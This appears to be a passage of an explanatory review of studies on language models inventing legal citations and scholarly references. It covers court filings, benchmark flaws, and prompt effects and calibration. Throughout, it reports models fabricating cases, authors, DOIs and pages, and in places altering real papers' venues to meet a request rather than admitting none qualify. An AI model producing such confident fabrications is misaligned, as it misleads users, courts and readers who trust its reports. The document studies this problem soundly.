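To test whether a different instruction would help, the researchers told three open models not to guess if they were unsure of a citation, but to explain the legal issue without inventing case names or reporter details. Each model answered 9,798 questions with and without this instruction.

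| Model | Misleading answers, original prompt | Misleading answers, told not to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 98% |

The improvement came entirely from abstaining. Almost none of the answers were correct under either prompt, so the models lost almost no correct answers by declining more often. An instruction to abstain can therefore reduce misleading citations, but these models were poor at identifying when to follow it. They should have declined nearly every question, but even Llama declined only 37%.

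The absolute scores are uncertain because another language model did the grading. The grader in this experiment gave Qwen3-14B an F1 score of about 0.1 out of 100 with the original prompt, while the grader in the main test gave it 2.5 and 6.3 on the same two tasks. The comparison between prompts is more reliable because the same grader assessed both.

#### Are models better at checking citations?

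Models scored much higher when asked whether a given citation was correct than when asked to produce one. Chen and colleagues conclude that verifying citations is easier than generating them. This may be true, but their scoring rules exaggerate the difference.

In one task, models had to find and correct a wrong volume, page or reporter. An answer earned 40 points out of 100 if it noticed a real error but didn't supply the right correction, or if it claimed an error in a correct citation. A model that always claimed an error and never corrected one would score 40. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48, so there is little evidence that they could tell correct citations from incorrect ones.

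Mistral 7B scored 96 on another task, which was to judge whether a particular case supports a legal principle. But in the paper's example of a wrong citation, the correct case is named in the first sentence of the question, so a model could notice the mismatch by reading carefully, without knowing the cases.

The task of identifying a case from an anonymous description has a similar flaw, because naming a wrong case earns 40 points. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44, about what a model would get by naming a wrong case nearly every time.

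### Pinpoint pages and newer models

Neither study asked for pinpoint pages, so there is no comparable error rate for them. Pinpoints are probably harder to recall than first pages, because every full citation of a case repeats its first page, while the pinpoint changes with the passage. However, a wrong pinpoint is less likely to be a fabrication, since any guess within the right range is a real page, as with paragraph numbers.

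The two studies also leave out the strongest current models. LegalCiteBench tested commercial models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none from the generation of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6. Fable 5.1 invented no sections in the test on Thai statutes, so older results are a poor guide to the best current models. Case law could still be harder, because there are far more cases than statutes and writers rarely mention most of them.

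More recent work on case law has mostly tested legal argument rather than recall of citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by the legal AI company Harvey on briefs written by AI. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The cases behind these errors were real, but the models could search a case law database in part of the test, so the results are weak evidence about what they would invent from memory.

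### What court filings add

Citations invented by language models have appeared in court filings. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 in June 2023 for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". A real case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, has a similar name but is unrelated. The judge attached the fake opinion to the ruling as a warning, and Lexis and Westlaw both briefly imported its text, with links to the other fake cases it cited.

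Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. Its three main categories are fabricated, false quotes and misrepresented. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Other entries involve no invented cases. In the entries for 13 November 2025, the only problem listed for a Vermont lawyer is one false quotation, and the only problem listed in a New York disciplinary case is three misrepresented decisions.

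The database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

#### Are invented cases becoming less common?

New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

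Some of the decline may disappear as older rulings are added to the database. Courts rule on a filing weeks or months after receiving it, and Charlotin may find the ruling later still. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases in the version last updated on 10 October. The database therefore gained 150 cases in about six weeks, more than the 117 listed for the entire fourth quarter at that point, which suggests that some were older decisions.

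Even if invented cases are becoming rarer, other errors may be taking their place. Robert links to a November 2026 report that raises this possibility, and the mistakes in Harvey's test are consistent with it. The UNC Law Library points to *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms*, a 2026 decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago that discusses a false quotation from a real case. But these examples do not establish a trend, since *Mata* already had false quotations and misrepresented cases. Counting each of Charlotin's categories by quarter would be a better test.

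A change in the kinds of errors that reach court would not necessarily mean that models had changed. Hicks describes a free tool that checks citations against a public database of more than 18 million. If lawyers use such tools before filing, the tools will catch many invented cases but not false quotations or misrepresented holdings, which lawyers can find only by reading the opinion. Courts are also more likely to miss these errors, so the database that records errors in filings probably undercounts them. Invented cases still reach court too. In June 2026, Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers caught citing fake cases had filed a corrected brief containing more of them.

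#### Why filings cannot give a rate

Nobody knows how many court filings used AI, so we can't calculate how often AI fabricates material in them. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. However, one AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

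The count of fabrications is incomplete too. Charlotin's database includes a case only if someone noticed the problem, a court discussed it, and Charlotin found the decision. American cases are easier to find because the court records are more accessible, but even their counts differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, Lexis had 889 decisions with its warning about such citations, and Westlaw had 797. All three count decisions rather than citations, so a brief with ten invented cases can count the same as a brief with one false quotation.

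The filings also provide little information about which models fabricate citations. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 466 did not identify the AI tool. When the tool is known, the prompt usually isn't, and the tool may have had access to a legal database. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give an error rate for what lawyers submit, but would miss the false citations they removed before filing.

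## Which parts of a scholarly reference do models get wrong, and for which papers?

Rarity and specificity act together in scholarly references. People repeat a paper's title more often than its page numbers, so models should learn a famous paper's title long before its page numbers, and may learn neither for an obscure paper.

### One hundred references from memory

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without search access, for five "recent academic papers" on each of 20 computer science topics. The prompt requested each paper's authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no known paper.

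To measure how close the real references came to the truth, Niimi used a program that converts text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Identical texts score 1. The scores rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count on Google Scholar, with a correlation of 0.75:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Each doubling of the citation count therefore adds about 0.06. Niimi also fitted an S-shaped curve with a midpoint at about 90 citations, and interprets that midpoint as the point where the model begins to shift from making up details to remembering them. The study reports near-verbatim recall from about 1,200 citations upward.

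The 68 partly wrong references show which details depend most on a paper's fame:

| Field | Correlation between being correct and log citations |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

Models began to get titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts. They nearly always got co-authors and journals wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and were unreliable on volume and page numbers even for famous papers. This order fits the explanation that models learn what appears repeatedly in their training data. The year is an exception, because its accuracy was unrelated to citation count.

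### One wrong reference, field by field

One of the partly wrong references was for "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks", a paper with 12,218 citations:

| Field | GPT-4.1's version | Actual paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Correct | |
| Authors | Lewis, Perez, Piktus, Petroni, Karpukhin, Goyal, Riedel | The same seven and five others |
| Year | 2023 | 2020 |
| Journal or proceedings | Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics | Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems |
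| Volume | 11 | 33 |
| Pages | 945–963 | 9459–9474 |

A reader who doesn't know the paper would see nothing wrong with this reference. The seven authors did write the paper, and the journal is real and publishes work of this kind. Volume 11 is the journal's 2023 volume, so it matches the wrong year. Two other wrong references in the study share this pattern, including one that places a 2022 paper in volume 36 of the *Advances*, which is the 2023 volume. Counting wrong fields can therefore overstate the number of separate errors, since a wrong year or journal leads to a wrong volume.

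The model in Niimi's study may have copied the year from the prompt's example or chosen one that sounded recent, so its wrong years may have little to do with memory. The study prints four wrong references beside the real ones, and all four are dated 2023, although the papers appeared between 2020 and 2022. The prompt asked for recent papers, and its example of the required format was dated 2023. The model also had to write the year before the title. Niimi suggests a different explanation, that the model guesses a year from when research on the topic was most active.

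The analysis of fields also leaves out the 15 fully correct references, which all have the right year and include papers with tens of thousands of citations. Including them would probably produce some relation between a paper's citation count and whether the year is correct.

Models can also get a field wrong in trying to meet the user's request. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, found that when the prompt asked for journal articles only, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes changed the publication venue of a real conference paper.

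### Blending similar papers

A model can get even an often-repeated reference wrong, because it may have seen several similar references many times each. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 instead gave "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", in *Communications of the ACM*, 2023. The main title comes from the 2014 paper, the journal comes from the 2020 one, and the authors fit both. The subtitle is that of a well-known 2013 survey of representation learning by Yoshua Bengio, one of Goodfellow's co-authors, and two colleagues.

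Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that retrieves the stored pattern closest to a cue. If the stored patterns are too similar, the network can settle on a mixture of them. This is an analogy, as Niimi acknowledges, and not evidence about what happens inside GPT-4.1.

Blending also happens on less popular subjects. When asked about RFM analysis, a marketing method, GPT-4.1 combined two authors from one real paper, the start of another real paper's title, and the name of a real journal.

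These blends make it hard to say how many references were fabricated. Niimi counted the Goodfellow reference as a partly wrong version of the 2020 article, which has 19,612 citations. No paper has the title that GPT-4.1 gave, so a checker who required an exact title match would have counted the reference as fabricated.

### Are there really thresholds at 90 and 1,200 citations?

The upper threshold, 1,248 citations, is the citation count of the least cited paper that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly. It does not mark the point above which references are reliable, since the four wrong references printed in the study are all for papers with more citations, from 2,613 to 19,612. At 1,200 citations, the fitted line predicts a similarity of only 0.75, which is lower than the 0.80 scored by a reference with made-up co-authors, journal, volume and pages. The S-shaped curve does not reach 95%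 of its maximum until about 25,000 citations.

Another comparison in the study probably overstates the effect of citations. Niimi gave 2 points for a correct reference, 1 for a partly wrong one and 0 for an invented one. References above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.25 points, and the rest averaged 0.73. These averages include the 17 invented papers, which have no citations and so presumably all fell in the lower group. Without them, the lower group would average about 1.09, and most of the gap would disappear.

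The largest problem is that GPT-4.1 chose the papers. It presumably named papers it had some information about, so the study can't show how often it would be right if a user asked about a particular paper with 90 citations. Other models also tend to name highly cited papers when the choice is left to them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields, and the real papers they named had median citation counts of 359 to 1,133, depending on the model.

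The sample is also small and covers one model and one discipline. The thresholds are based on 81 references, although 83 matched a real paper, and the study doesn't explain the difference. The prompt allowed GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty but not to add an explanation, so its output could not include a warning that a paper might not exist. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than either threshold.

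Choosing the topics in advance avoids part of the selection problem. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of published works to subjects with fewer than 50. References were more accurate on topics with more published work. Among 16 models of known size, model size and the number of works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. The models still chose which papers to name within each topic, so the results reflect the topic's rarity more than the paper's.

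### Other tests without search

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references from nine open models on 50 computing topics. In every model, authors were the least accurate of the four main fields, followed by the journal or conference, with title and year roughly level. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave 15 references at a time, it got the authors right in 13%, the journal or conference in 39%, the title in 40% and the year in 41%. Only 8% were correct in every field.

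The two studies probably measured different things, which would explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that models learn first authors early. A model can correctly name Lewis as a paper's first author and still fail to list the other 11 authors. The year also looks easier here, partly because a model can narrow it to a few plausible options based on roughly when the topic was popular.

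The same Qwen model apparently got 54% of DOIs right, a higher share than for any other part of the reference. A DOI is a permanent code that identifies a publication online, and it would be strange for a model to reproduce a paper's code more accurately than its title. The checking program looked up the DOI first, so it may have counted real DOIs as correct even when they belonged to other papers.

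*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of bibliographic records, found much worse results for DOIs in a smaller test. A model left the DOI blank for 38 of 50 publications and gave a wrong one for the other 12. Eight of the 12 DOIs led nowhere, and four led to other publications. The model therefore fabricated a DOI for 16% of all the publications, but for two-thirds of those where it gave one.

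Newer models do better but still get details wrong. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and basic details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. With brief reasoning, 78.3% of its references matched a real paper, and 61.5% also had the right details. With more reasoning, these figures rose to 84.8% and 71.7%. So even with more reasoning, at least 13% of references seem to name a real paper but have a wrong or missing year or a conflicting identifier. The check did not cover volumes or pages, which are likely to be worse.

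### References produced with web search

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) avoided the main weakness of the GPT-4.1 study by choosing the papers themselves. They gave models the title and first author of 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a format that stores every detail in a labelled field.

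The three models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all had web search and used it for 97.4% of references, so the results reflect how well models find and copy details as well as what they remember. The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of references were correct in every field.

| Field | Highly cited papers | Rarely cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
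| First author | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Year | 99% | 88% | 67% |
| Journal or conference | 97% | 88% | 67% |
| Title | 91% | 74% | 72% |
| Volume | 90% | 83% | 57% |
| DOI | 90% | 73% | 52% |
| Pages | 93% | 75% | 41% |

Accuracy fell furthest for page numbers, as we would expect from the link between specificity and rarity. The prompt already contained the title and first author, so accuracy on those fields is little evidence of what the model remembered. Most title errors were small differences in wording or formatting. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname to be right, accuracy on authors fell from 91% to 80%, often because the model had shortened the list.

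Search makes it harder to explain the differences between the columns, because obscure and new papers are rarer in training text and may also have fewer web pages for a search tool to find. GPT-5 did not use search for 49 papers, 48 of them highly cited, and got 85% of their fields right. This suggests that it can recall many famous references well without search, but the group is small and was selected by the model's own decisions about when to search.

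Most of the errors were omissions. Models left out 10.1% of fields, invented values for 1.8%, gave values from a different paper for 1.0% and got 3.5% partly right. Of the nine fields, they left out the issue number most often and invented pages most often, at 4.5%. The fall in accuracy for pages from 93% to 41% therefore doesn't mean that fabrication rose by the same amount.

#### A wrong paper or a wrong detail

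The errors took two main forms. In one, the model returned a consistent reference to the wrong paper. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5 for a 2016 study of where a urinary tract cancer returns after surgery. It returned a different study of the same disease, by the same first author and from the same year, with a journal, volume and pages that fit one another. Checking that the reference exists would not reveal this mistake.

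In the other form, the model cited the right paper but got one or two details wrong. Gemini 3 Flash gave the right authors, title, year and conference for a paper on social networks, but put it on pages 539–547 instead of 548–556. Both ranges are nine pages long, so the model may have stored the paper's length but not its position in the volume. Or it may have copied the range from a web page that numbered the volume differently, in which case it repeated an error instead of inventing one.

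Of the 1,372 references with any error, 65% had only one or two wrong or missing fields. Another 14 references (1%) met the strict definition of a wrong paper, which required at least three fields to come from a different publication. The remaining third had several errors of mixed kinds. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time, but a wrong title often appeared with the right author.

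#### Recent papers

As with recent court cases, models have seen little or no text about the newest papers. This may explain why *GhostCite* (2026), a test of 13 models, found that the hallucination rate rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. But an invented paper has no true publication date, so if models tend to give invented papers recent dates, as GPT-4.1 may have done, these rates will exaggerate how much worse models do on recent papers.

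### Nonexistent references in published research

Large numbers of invented references now appear in the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host early versions of papers, and PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical research. They searched for each title in several databases and counted how many they couldn't find.

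Some real references also fail such a check, because of misspellings or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline, and attributed only the excess above it to hallucination. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

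That total is a projection, since the data end in August and the researchers assumed the trend continued. Almost two-thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample of papers and apparently scaled up the result. Papers with more signs of AI writing had more titles missing from databases, which supports the researchers' explanation, though other changes since 2022 could also have raised the number.

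The count covers only nonexistent titles, so it misses many false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, describes a published reference with the wrong year and none of the paper's three actual authors. The audit would accept this reference because its title is real.

### What do models insert when they can't remember?

Models often seem to invent authors as well as titles. In the arXiv references, author names on nonexistent papers were 22% less likely than those in real references to match a known researcher. When a name did match, that researcher had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references.

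A likely explanation is that a model without a specific memory uses names it has often seen in writing about the topic. This would also explain why the blended papers borrow so much from famous ones. The models that credited Justice Story or Justice McLean with too many Supreme Court opinions made a similar mistake.

Other causes could produce the same pattern. Prolific researchers have more papers on more subjects, so an invented name is more likely to match a prolific researcher by chance. Authors may also delete references with unfamiliar names and keep those with names they recognise. The audit data also cannot show which references a model wrote from memory and which it produced with a search tool. Zhao and colleagues found a similar preference for prominent researchers among the real references in the same papers, which suggests that the tendency is not limited to invented ones.

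Models sometimes produce references with placeholder names rather than famous ones. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of fabricated references at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, includes one credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe", common placeholders of a kind that appears often in training text. The article doesn't exist, but the authors, journal, volume and pages listed for it all have the right form.

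An invented reference can become less rare once it is published, because other researchers may copy it and future models may train on the copies. Of the nonexistent references in a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85% were still there when journals published the papers. The audit would miss some of the most copied invented references, because it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

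## Does asking for more precise references produce more invented ones?

The wording of a request can affect invented references, as well as the fame of the papers. Someone who wants references on depression could make the request more specific in four ways:

- a narrower topic, such as app-based treatments for depression
- more details for each paper, such as its page numbers and DOI
- a set number of references, such as 20
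- a restriction on which papers count, such as only those from the past five years

Researchers have used "specificity" for several of these, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict. The evidence for more invented references is strongest for requests restricted to recent years, mixed for requests on narrower topics, and weak for the other two.

### Narrower topics

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews. They chose one heavily studied condition (major depression), one with less research (binge eating disorder) and one with less still (body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance). For each condition, they requested a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments, each with at least 20 references,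 preferably from the past ten years. They looked up all 176 references by hand and found that GPT-4o had invented 35 (19.9%).

| Condition | Review | References | Invented | Real references with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | General | 35 | 3% | 24% |
| Depression | Specialised | 33 | 9% | 50% |
| Binge eating | General | 36 | 17% | 40% |
| Binge eating | Specialised | 24 | 46% | 38% |
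| Body dysmorphic | General | 31 | 32% | 86% |
| Body dysmorphic | Specialised | 17 | 24% | 46% |
| All three | General | 102 | 17% | 45% |
| All three | Specialised | 74 | 24% | 46% |

The condition made a clear difference. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The effect of the prompt was much less clear. Across all three conditions, a gap as large as that between 17% and 24% would arise about a fifth of the time even if the prompts made no difference. The increase was statistically significant only for binge eating disorder, and the rate fell for body dysmorphic disorder.

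Errors in the real references also followed no consistent pattern. They were significantly more common in the specialised review for depression but significantly less common in the one for body dysmorphic disorder.

GPT-4o also invented almost as many references in the general reviews (17) as in the specialised ones (18). The specialised rate was higher because those reviews contained only 56 real references, compared with 85 in the general ones. A narrower topic may therefore have left GPT-4o with fewer real papers to name, without making it invent more.

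Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the comparison rests on six reviews. Their statistical tests treat the references as independent, but references in the same review probably influence one another, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Digital treatment is also a fairly new research area, so any real effect could come from the papers' age rather than the topic's narrowness.

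A smaller study found no increase. In *Configuration Over Content*, reported at the health economics conference ISPOR Europe 2026, Campbell, Kallmes and Cichewicz asked a commercial model for reviews of how common type 2 diabetes is. They asked first about a whole national population, then about South Asian women, then about South Asian women in a narrow age band. The share of invented references stayed level or fell as the question narrowed.

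The model's settings mattered far more. It invented 1 of 71 references with reasoning on, when it works through intermediate steps before answering, and 21 of 54 with reasoning off. The free version invented 5 of 27. Turning on web search did not help when reasoning was off.

This is good evidence that settings can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that narrow topics are safe. The model invented only 27 references in total, too few to rule out a moderate effect across three versions of the question. A review about a narrow group can also cite general studies of diabetes, so a narrower question doesn't necessarily require more obscure papers. And the model could choose how many references to give, while GPT-4o had a target of at least 20. (All three researchers work for Nested Knowledge, which sells software for literature reviews, and they recommend purpose-built tools of that general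 kind.)

### Restrictions to recent years

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) test the effect of wording most directly, in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* They gave four models 144 research questions from across the sciences and humanities, without search, and varied the instructions. The basic prompt asked for a paragraph with five references. Another version also required the papers to come from a given range of years.

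A program compared each reference with two scholarly databases and labelled it real, fabricated or unresolved. The table leaves out the unresolved ones.

| Model | Real, any year | Real, restricted years | Fabricated, any year | Fabricated, restricted years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38% | 12% | 16% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 2% | 28% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9% | 1% | 44% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 1% | 37% | 39% |

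At most 2.6% of references were dated outside the required range, and the models kept giving about five references each time. We would expect this if training rewards giving a complete answer over admitting that few known papers qualify.

Models changing the dates of real papers to fit the range could explain some of the fall in real references, but not the rise in fabricated ones. The program scored each reference from 0 to 1, with 0.60 for the title, 0.20 for the authors, 0.15 for the year and 0.05 for the journal or conference. It labelled a reference fabricated only if the score was below 0.60. A real paper with its correct title would score at least 0.60, so a changed date alone couldn't make it count as fabricated.

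The true fabrication rates are probably higher than those in the table. When the researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand, they judged 16 to be fabricated and four to be real.

The experiment can't separate the effect of a date restriction from the effect of asking for recent papers, because every range ended in 2025 and the typical one covered five years. Since models have seen so little text about the newest papers, a restriction to the 1990s on a well-studied topic might do much less harm. Testing old and new ranges of the same length would separate the two effects.

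Naser's audit of 69,557 citations from ten models supports the idea that models hallucinate more citations when asked for recent work. The hallucination rate was 55.0% when prompts asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and 74.1% when they asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The rate rose for all ten models, by between 12 and 24 percentage points.

Across all prompts, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates probably understate how often the models were wrong when citing from memory, because in some prompts they only had to choose papers from a supplied list. That would also explain why the overall rate, about 42%, is lower than the rate for either wording.

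However, many of the citations counted as hallucinated probably referred to real papers but got details wrong. When Naser accepted looser matches, the models' hallucination rates fell to between 9% and 24%. An AI model with web search looked up 75 of the citations that passed only the looser standard and confirmed 71 as real. The gap between the two wordings may therefore include many garbled references to real recent papers.

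Automated checks can be badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced to anything online. The revised version withdraws that result and attributes it to errors in the audit. Comparisons between prompts are less vulnerable because the same checker assesses both sets of references. But if databases cover the newest papers less completely, the checker will still overstate how much asking for recent work increases fabrication.

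### Other restrictions

A restriction can also cause false references when it excludes the papers a model can cite most accurately. In a 2026 experiment, Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computing topics. Asking for journal articles excluded much of the best-known work on these topics, which appeared at conferences.

With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, the models mostly ignored the restriction. About 75% of GPT-5.2's references and 66% of Gemini's were conference papers or preprints, usually real ones. With more reasoning, these shares fell to 13% and 26%, but false references became more common. The share of real papers mislabeled as journal articles rose from 5% to 11% for GPT-5.2 and from 7% to 13% for Gemini. Out of 250 references, completely invented ones rose from 20 to 27 for GPT-5.2, which could easily be chance, and from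 15 to 30 for Gemini.

Of the 57 references that the models invented with more reasoning, 25 were to survey papers. A title such as "a comprehensive review" fits any topic, so a survey is easy to invent when a model has to supply another journal article.

Niimi did not run the same prompts without the restriction, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the restriction increased invention. It does suggest that models can do more harm by obeying a restriction than by ignoring it. An honest reply would have listed fewer than ten articles or noted that the key papers were not in journals, but the prompt ruled out explanations and required every field.

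These results seem to conflict with those of Campbell and colleagues, whose model invented references far less often with reasoning on. Their model could leave out a doubtful reference, but that can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.5 also benefited from more reasoning in an earlier test that asked for 20 references per paper. The journal restriction probably matters too. Reasoning may help a model recall real papers, but it also makes the model more likely to notice that those papers break the rules.

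A milder restriction had little effect on how often models invented references. For *Accuracy and Error Patterns of References Generated by Large Language Models*, Adıgüzel and Çeler (2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026 for references on ten questions about endodontics, the branch of dentistry that includes root canal treatment. One prompt asked for five references. A second required papers listed in PubMed, the main database of medical research. A third told the model to act as an expert librarian and give only real, verifiable references with correct DOIs.

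Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three prompts. The model mattered much more, with 79% of Claude's references entirely correct compared with 25% of ChatGPT's. Only two of the 300 references were completely invented, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of prompt wording on how often references are invented.

Among real references, wrong titles rose from 24% to 37% and wrong journals from 13% to 24% with the PubMed restriction, although wrong authors fell from 18% to 6%. Wrong titles and journals were least common with the librarian prompt, at 17% and 9%. The researchers treated the three prompts as increasing levels of specificity, but there is little reason to expect the last two to have the same effect. The PubMed prompt limits which papers count, while the librarian prompt mostly asks the model to be careful. The researchers also ran each prompt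 only once per question and model, and the public chat interfaces may have searched the web.

### A set number of references

Asking for more references at once does not seem harmful in itself. *GhostCite* compared requests for 10, 20 and 30 references in 40 fields of computer science and found no consistent effect across its 13 models. But these were large fields such as computer vision, where a model could draw on far more than 30 papers.

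Asking for a set number of references should produce more invented ones when that number exceeds the relevant papers the model can cite accurately. If a model can accurately cite 12 papers on a topic, it can answer a request for 10 without inventing any. A request for 30 leaves it 18 short, so it must invent papers, include less relevant ones, or return a shorter list.

The mental health reviews offer weak evidence of this. Researchers had run only about a dozen trials of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, and GPT-4o invented nearly half of the references in that review. There were even fewer trials for body dysmorphic disorder, but GPT-4o gave 17 references instead of the target of 20 and invented a smaller share of them. These are only two reviews, and both could also cite work other than trials. Requests for 5, 20 and 40 references on the same narrow topic would be a better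 test.

Zhao, Tang and Qian also tried a prompt that asked for eight references instead of five. The share of real references rose from 38% to 48% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9% to 2% for Qwen. Claude may have memorised more real papers. However, the prompt also asked for a survey organised into several approaches, so the request for more references may not have caused these changes.

### More details for each reference

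None of these experiments varied only the number of details a reference had to include. As with legal citations, each added detail is another chance for a mistake, so asking for more details should lower the share of fully correct references. It may not increase the number of invented papers, because a reference can give the wrong page number for a real paper.

Asking for a DOI can make invented papers easier to catch. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 references it invented in the mental health reviews. Of these, 21 led to unrelated articles and 12 did not work, so a reader who followed each link and checked that it led to the right paper would have found a problem with all 33.

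### Asking for references at all

Naser asked models to explain topics, explicitly instructed them not to cite anything, and found no citations in 3,030 replies. Naser concludes that the request to cite causes the hallucinations, but this result shows only that models can follow an instruction not to cite. It doesn't show whether they would volunteer references without that instruction.

*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) compared 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the more common problem was unsupported claims, so removing the references doesn't make the rest of the text more reliable. The sample is small, averaging nine documents per system,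 and "inconsistent" references can include real papers with wrong details.

Suppose a model makes ten claims and can accurately cite a real source for six of them. If citations are optional, it might give those six references and leave the other four claims uncited. If the prompt requires a reference for every claim, it might invent the other four. The share of invented references would then rise from zero to 40%, although the claims and the sources the model can cite accurately are the same.

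The looser prompt is safer for someone who plans to copy the reference list without checking it. A reader who checks every reference may learn more from the stricter prompt, because each invented reference points to a claim the model may have no source for. Claims without references can be just as doubtful, but the reader has to search for the evidence from scratch.

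## Can models tell when a detail is beyond their knowledge, and do they say so?

Invented references and article numbers would do less harm if models marked them as doubtful. To do this, a model needs some internal signal that separates details it learned from details it is guessing, and its reply has to reflect that signal. Experiments since 2022 suggest that models usually have such a signal. How often their replies reflect it varies greatly between models, and the signal may help least with precise details of well-known sources.

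### How to measure calibration

A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To compute the expected calibration error, which Dahl and colleagues used for case law, researchers usually sort answers into bands of similar confidence, find the gap in each band, and weight it by the band's share of the answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

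Suppose a model gives 100 article numbers and states its confidence in each. These figures are invented:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 25 points |

The error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 25, or 12 percentage points. This model is overconfident in every band, and the gap is largest in the band where its confidence is lowest.

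A single calibration score for a whole test can hide the effect of rarity. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of 200 answers, 100 about a famous law and 100 about an obscure one. If it gets 95 right on the famous law and 65 on the obscure one, its overall accuracy is 80% and its calibration error is zero. Yet it is overconfident by 15 percentage points on the obscure law and underconfident by the same amount on the famous one.

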